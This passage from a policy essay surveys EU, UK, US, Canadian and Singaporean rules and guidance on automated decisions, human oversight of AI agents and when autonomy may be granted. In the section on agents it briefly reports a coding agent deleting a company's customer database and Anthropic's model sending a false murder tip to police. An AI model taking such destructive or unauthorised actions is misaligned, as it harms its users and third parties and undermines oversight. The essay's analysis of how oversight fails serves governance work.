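Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A system already on the market by then must meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone modifies them.

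A private lender therefore has an incentive to launch its model before December 2027 and then change it as little as possible. That would be bad, because a model that nobody updates gets worse as jobs, wages and prices change. A benefits office can delay for longer, but not indefinitely.

The amendments also widen the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and the organisation has first considered using less sensitive or artificial data. This may make it easier for a lender to check lawfully whether it wrongly refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, but the amendments don't require organisations to make such checks.

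### California, Colorado and federal credit law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest is a set of rules on automated decision-making technology that California's privacy agency completed in 2025. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses already using the technology for these decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

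The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the ICO's. A business that can't meet it must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception lets the business offer an appeal to a qualified person instead.

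California's rules may do little for the nurse, however. The state's privacy law excludes personal information already subject to the federal financial privacy act, and that act covers most of what someone provides when applying for a personal loan. Although the rules explicitly name lending, they could impose more duties on an employer or landlord in California than on a consumer lender.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess high-risk systems regularly and offer appeals with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, and relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions,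 the correction of wrong data and human review. Colorado has therefore moved from making companies look for unfairness towards helping individuals object to it, and its law shares the UK's weakness that many people won't object.

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. If the refusal relied on a credit report, federal law also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, so that the applicant can dispute mistakes. The lender's duty to give reasons applies even if an officer signs the refusal, but the applicant has no general right to have a person reconsider the loan.

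### What the lender has to do

Suppose the lender operates in the EU, the UK and the United States, and stops reviewing refusals individually on 1 March 2027. The table lists the lender's main duties from that day, assuming it can rely on one of Article 22's exceptions in the EU.

| | EU | UK | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants | That the decision is automated, how it works and what it may mean for them | That it has made an automated decision about them | The specific main reasons for a refusal, and the source of any credit report |
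| Record | Which exception it relies on and why | How a person was involved, if it claims that one was | The application and the notice of refusal, usually for 25 months |
| Assess | The risks to applicants, before the change | The same | Whether it discriminates unlawfully, though no general rule requires an impact assessment |
| Offer | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the refusal | The same | A chance to dispute errors in the credit report |

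In the EU, the lender also has to follow the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If assessing a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their view and have a person review the decision. This right applies even if a loan officer signs the refusal. That is probably a better design than Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions, because no one has to establish how carefully the officer reviewed the case.

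The AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply on 1 March. The lender would be wise to prepare for them anyway, because replacing the model or adding a major new source of data after 2 December 2027 could count as a substantial modification. The lender would then need trained overseers, logs, notices and a fundamental rights impact assessment. The evidence for that assessment will be much easier to collect while officers still read the refusals.

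The reviews shouldn't take too much time. If 5 per cent of the 4,000 refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs 100 hours of officers' time a month, compared with the 667 hours it used to spend. But the officer has to do more than look at the same score again. In the nurse's case, that means reading the hospital's letter, considering the savings and having the authority to approve the loan. An officer who needs the supplier's permission to depart from the score can't provide meaningful human intervention.

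Even a lender that did all this could keep wrongly refusing nearly 80 people a month. Article 22 and its UK replacement give rights to individuals, and neither sets a maximum error rate. If a lender corrects the nurse's refusal, neither law specifically requires it to check other applicants on parental leave for the same error. Discrimination law may require the lender to fix a pattern of such errors if the system puts women at a particular disadvantage, though someone has to find the pattern first.

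### Agents whose acts are not decisions about a person

All these rules on automated decisions are written for cases where a system evaluates someone and the result affects that person, but much of what AI agents do doesn't fit that description. If a coding agent deletes a company's customer database, thousands of customers may lose their records, but the agent hasn't assessed any of them. When Anthropic's model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, it didn't make a decision about an identified person either. Article 22 would give nobody the right to contest these acts, and the UK's safeguards wouldn't apply.

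Other laws cover some of the consequences. Accidentally destroying personal data can be a data breach under the GDPR, so the company may have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours. Lewis Silkin notes that the Council wants to extend this to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. A regulator might then never learn that an agent had deleted customers' order histories. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover some destroyed data, but not data that people use for professional purposes. A business that loses its own records would have to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

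The AI Act's oversight duties don't fill this gap, because they depend on a system's intended use. A general coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, however much damage it could do with the wrong permissions. According to Orrick, the July amendments give the EU's AI Office sole authority to supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both. That would include an agent like Claude Code, but supervision by the AI Office doesn't require a person to approve the agent's commands.

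Some agents will come under the decision rules without their users noticing. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to deal with 60 enquiries about a flat. The agent reads the messages, looks up the applicants, ranks them and drafts 55 rejections, which the landlord sends with one click. The ranking determines who gets a viewing, even though no step looks like a formal decision, and the landlord has relied on that ranking at least as heavily as the bank relied on SCHUFA's score. If losing the chance of a home is significant enough, the 55 people have the same rights as the nurse, but they are unlikely to use them because the rejection looks like an ordinary message from a landlord.

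## Ethics frameworks and guidance for granting autonomy

European data protection law gives the nurse ways to challenge a refusal, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for the lender or determine which messages a landlord's AI agent may send by itself. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published guidance that addresses some of these gaps. For a benefits office that wants to stop signing claims, the guidance is useful only if it specifies when staff may stop, and it protects claimants only if the office follows it.

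### What the general principles leave open

The 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability. They state that it is often neither possible nor desirable for a person to be able to intervene in every decision. Other things being equal, they call for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. This is sensible, but the office can't use it to decide whether to check 300 files or 3,000 before withdrawing its officials.

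The OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call for safeguards such as the capacity for human oversight. They also call for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. More than 40 governments have endorsed the principles, but they aren't legally binding.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI comes closest to a rule, though it isn't binding. It allows people to give up control in limited contexts, but says a person should make the final decision when the outcome is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. An official might conclude that a person must decide any refusal that could lead to an eviction. The official's managers could reply that a refusal is easy to reverse because the office can pay arrears. The recommendation doesn't settle which is right.

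In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI risk management framework in 2023. Organisations that adopt it are expected to define who oversees a system, document how that oversight works and make someone responsible for switching the system off if it performs badly. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets it. A certified organisation must assess how its systems could affect people, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that any system is accurate. A lender could document that it wrongly refuses 80 people a month, accept that risk and still be certified.

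These five documents have to cover everything from spam filters to surgical robots, so they can't reasonably set a single threshold for granting autonomy. They are useful lists of what an organisation needs to consider, but two benefits offices could follow all five and reach opposite conclusions about whether a person should sign refusals.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has a more definite rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact, and the level determines whether a system may decide alone. The directive is mandatory for federal institutions and may also cover AI agents that carry out transactions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). It doesn't bind provinces or most private companies. Canada has no comprehensive federal AI law, because the bill that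 might have become one died in January 2025, as *SCITUS* (2026) recounts.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. This avoids a weakness of the GDPR's Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing and so gives organisations a reason to add a person who simply approves the system's output.

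A department determines a system's level by completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the level. The table shows the tool's score bands, the number of peer reviewers that the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires, and the rule on final decisions in the directive's 2023 text.

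| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision | Peer reviewers before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Only a person | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Only a person | At least two |

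The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that people should review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them. The adopted wording may differ, so departments should check it. But the assessment tool's page, updated in October 2025, still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

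### How a score can remove the official

The level depends partly on what the department does to reduce the risks. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy assessments. If a department gets at least 80 per cent of these points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score.

Suppose the benefits system scores 95 out of 169, or 56 per cent. That puts it in Level III, so an official must make every final decision. If the office also gets 60 of the 75 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, which moves the system to Level II and lets it refuse claims by itself. The office may deserve some credit for its audit trails, but a wrong refusal still harms a claimant as much as before. The office gets the deduction for having safeguards, whether or not anyone has measured how many errors they prevent.

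Serious consequences alone can't put a system in Level III either, because the questions about the type of decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, or 36 per cent. The other points must come from areas such as the algorithm and the data, and the data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions. In practice, a system with very serious effects will usually score points elsewhere too.

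More worryingly, the tool tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk, a department can get a lower score by not finding out the answer.

Peer review is meant to catch such problems. The reviewer first checks the questionnaire and confirms the level, and shouldn't continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. However, the department chooses them and may pay them, though it has to manage conflicts of interest. Reviewers don't have to rerun the system to check its results, so a reviewer could check the documents thoroughly but miss how many claims the system gets wrong.

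The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, so outsiders can look for gaps. It only has to consider publishing a response that explains which recommendations it rejected.

### What a Canadian claimant gets

Under the 2023 text, a department had to tell people about the automated system from Level II upwards. At those levels, it also had to explain its decision to anyone it refused a benefit. The 2024 draft would have extended the notice to Level I. It also proposed telling claimants which factors mattered most, which is much more useful than a general notice on a website.

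Appeals get less attention. The 2023 text required departments to tell people about any existing recourse but didn't create a new right of appeal. The draft added that recourse should be timely, effective and easy to access. It would also have required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct the system. Such a rule could have helped Michigan's agency, which kept losing appeals without changing its method.

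The directive is clearer about who is responsible. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official whom the department head names, must make sure that the department meets the requirements. The 2023 text also required approval from the department head before a Level III system could operate, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for Level IV. An official who breaks the rules can face consequences under the government's compliance framework. But a directive is an internal government instruction, not a statute, so a claimant may find it hard to enforce in court.

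The rule for Levels III and IV assumes that a human decision is a safeguard. The 2023 text required staff training but didn't require departments to measure whether their officials caught errors. An official with 30 seconds per file could arguably satisfy the requirement that a person make the final decision. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the AI governance group AIGS Canada, calls for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and compulsory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group wants safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. Such safeguards seem right for a Level IV system but would be excessive for one that sorts routine address changes.

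### Singapore's rules for agents

Canada's level applies to a whole system, while Singapore's framework focuses more on individual actions. This suits AI agents better because the same agent can take harmless actions, such as reading files, and destructive ones, such as deleting a database. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the framework as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MDDI, the ministry responsible for IMDA, launched the first version in January, and its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance. Version 1.5 followed in May.

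IMDA accepts that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends that organisations first limit what an agent can do, then choose which of the remaining actions need approval.

The framework distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things it can do, from its *autonomy*, which is how freely it can choose between them. An agent in the benefits office could have a lot of autonomy in investigating a claim but only be able to read the records. If it has no access to the payment system, it can't stop anyone's payments, whatever it concludes. IMDA prefers such technical limits to written instructions, which an agent may fail to follow.

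Within those limits, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as making a payment or sending a message. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the agent should not be able to go ahead.

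The request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For very risky actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason whether they approve or reject. Requiring a reason only for rejections would make it easier to agree with the agent.

### How organisations apply it

Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. The company scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30 per cent, it finds the likely cause and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

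A reviewer checks a selection of the fully automated requests every two weeks. Dayos considers these actions safe to automate because it can reverse them all. This is optimistic for access requests, because the company can revoke access that the agent gave to the wrong person but can't take back the files that person has copied.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in stages from October 2025. It began with its own employees and less sensitive systems, and did not let the agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting to outside tools. By May 2026 it was starting to extend the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also let the agents run some commands in isolated environments without approval, to reduce the burden on approvers. IMDA describes the preparations for the second stage but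 gives no error rate or other result that the agents had to achieve first. Utah's original agreement for prescription renewals had the same weakness.

### Auditing the people who approve

Version 1.5 gives more attention to whether human approval works. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or a very short response time may mean that reviewers approve actions without thinking. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

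These measures take little effort, but they can mislead. If nineteen of the twenty officials in the benefits office barely look at their files, the one who reads them will stand out. Managers who want to raise a low override rate could also encourage officials to change correct decisions. IMDA's suggested measures don't include planting known errors.

IMDA also warns that people may lose the skills they need to take over when an agent fails. It recommends that organisations identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practical work to keep them. Organisations should also review important changes, and IMDA suggests that a change to an agent's autonomy may need a full governance review. This would be a good rule for companies whose supplier changes a default setting, but they can apply it only if they notice the change.

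Fairness gets much less detail. IMDA warns that agents may treat groups unfairly when they distribute grants or help with hiring. Its main list of suggested tests covers whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and handles errors, but not whether its error rates differ between groups. A benefits office could run every test on that list and still miss that its agent made far more mistakes on claims written in the applicant's second language.

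### Making the agency prove that its reviewers help

Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and proposed *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that any human role it proposes will work. The public could then examine these justifications, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process before going ahead.

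Suppose the benefits office planned to keep an official's signature on every refusal, and its officials caught 14 of 100 planted errors in a trial. Under Green's proposal, the office couldn't present the signature as an effective safeguard. It would have to improve the review, restrict the system to decisions that are safe without review, or give up the plan. Canada's directive requires a person to make the decision at the higher levels, but it doesn't first require a check of whether that person improves the decision.

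Official bodies have begun to share some of Green's doubts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, published a report in September 2025 on common false assumptions about human oversight and how to make oversight effective, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

The main drawback of Green's proposal is delay. If a system would make 5,000 fewer mistakes a year than the officials, each month of review means about 400 more wrong decisions. The proposal also doesn't require the existing process to pass the same test, however bad that process is. But a public examination might well have stopped Michigan's agency from averaging wages, and for accusations of fraud a few months of review is usually worth the delay. Repeating the full process for every small update would not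 be worthwhile, so an agency would need a quicker procedure for those.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an *autonomy certificate* for an AI agent, setting the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate on their scale of user roles, from operator to observer. The certificate would depend on the agent's technical specification and operating environment. To get one, the developer would have to submit evidence that the agent behaves acceptably at the requested level.

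Requiring a certificate from an outside body would take the final decision away from the company that sells the agent. If Claude Code had needed one, Anthropic would have had to convince that body before making auto mode the default. The body could have asked how often Anthropic's safety systems flagged sessions in each mode.

Certificates are harder to design for general-purpose agents. The same coding agent may be safe in a folder of test files and dangerous on a hospital's live database, so a certificate that ignored this difference would be almost useless. But issuing a separate certificate for every customer would be an enormous amount of work for the certifying body. It might be more practical to certify an agent for a type of environment, such as a computer with no network access, and make the customer responsible for keeping it there.

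The scale leaves out the people affected, so a certificate for decisions about people would have to come with other duties, such as giving those people a way to complain.

### Supporting the people who remain

The 2026 proposals by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi focus on supporting the people who oversee agents and preserving their skills. This is important for any organisation that assumes it can restore human approval later.

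In the benefits office, the remaining official could decide 20 ordinary claims a week without seeing the system's answers. At ten minutes each, that would take three hours and 20 minutes. The official would keep practising, and the office would get about 1,000 independent decisions a year to compare with the system's.

One well-practised official still can't do the work of twenty, so the office would also need people in other departments who had decided claims recently and could return at short notice. Managers are unlikely to pay for that every year if it is only recommended.

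### Where the frameworks agree and what they omit

| | Canada's directive | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before launch | Impact assessment, bias tests and, from Level II, peer review | Risk assessment, and tests of the agent and its controls |
| Notice | A public notice, and an explanation to people refused a benefit at Level II or above | Tell users that they are dealing with an agent and what it may do |
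| Named owner | A senior official responsible for the programme | Duties divided between teams, and an owner for each agent |
| Fairness monitoring | Bias tests before launch and scheduled checks of outcomes | Biased actions listed as a risk, but no routine comparison of groups |
| Appeal | Information about existing routes | A person to contact about a decision |
| Restoring human approval | Recovery plans at Levels III and IV in the 2023 text, in case the system is unavailable | Pausing or stopping an agent after serious alerts, with a fallback |

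Like UNESCO, both governments want more human involvement when a decision is serious or hard to reverse. Both expect organisations to test a system before using it and to monitor it afterwards. They also agree that an organisation remains responsible for what its system does. However, Singapore's framework is less strict about naming a person, because it lets an organisation assign an agent's identity to a department or even to a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't give a claimant the kind of explanation that accountability requires, so the organisation should name a person as well.

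Neither framework sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a wrong film recommendation matters less than a wrong accusation of fraud. But an organisation could at least be required to set its own figures and publish them before launch. Green's proposal would make much of this evidence public, and the body that issued autonomy certificates could require it for agents.

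The largest gap is in the conditions for restoring human approval. A plan for when the system is unavailable doesn't help when it is running but refusing the wrong people. IMDA's alerts respond to events such as attempts at unauthorised access, but an agent may misread one group's wage slips without ever attempting this. The office needs a condition based on results, such as requiring officials to sign refusals again if an audit finds more than a set number of errors in any group. Utah's newer medical pilots have automatic conditions of this kind for severe adverse events.

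Guidance on agents also gives little protection to people who aren't users. IMDA recommends giving users a contact person and clear information about the agent, but an organisation could follow this advice without informing the customers whose records the agent deletes.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Some of the strongest criticism of voluntary principles came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the EU's guidelines as a member of its expert group. In 2019 he called them an example of "ethics washing", in which companies use a debate about ethics to delay or avoid regulation. He complained that the group had weakened its proposed "red lines", the uses of AI that should be off limits.

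The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in the same year that principles are likely to work less well in AI than in medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long tradition of professional norms and can lose their licence. AI developers often work for companies whose interests differ from those of the people affected, and no comparable profession disciplines them.

A 2018 experiment gives some support to these doubts. Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their field. Asking them to consider a leading professional body's code of ethics made no significant difference to their answers. But reading a code once is weak guidance, and the experiment didn't test rules that employers build into their software. IMDA's recommendation to block an agent's access to certain tools, for example,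 doesn't rely on a developer remembering a principle.

Voluntary guidance can also change faster than law. IMDA published version 1.5 less than four months after the first version, using feedback from more than 60 companies. But companies that deploy agents have different interests from the people their agents affect. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the case studies come from companies and government agencies that have put the recommendations into practice. They are useful for designing an approval process, but organisations rarely volunteer to describe how their own process failed.

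An organisation can make voluntary guidance binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. The 2023 text of Canada's directive required federal departments that used proprietary software to keep the right to test it and have outsiders audit it. The benefits office could demand the same, along with complete logs and a technical block on any refusal that an official hasn't approved. A contract wouldn't stop the office from breaking its own rules, but if the office published them, claimants, journalists and auditors could point out breaches.
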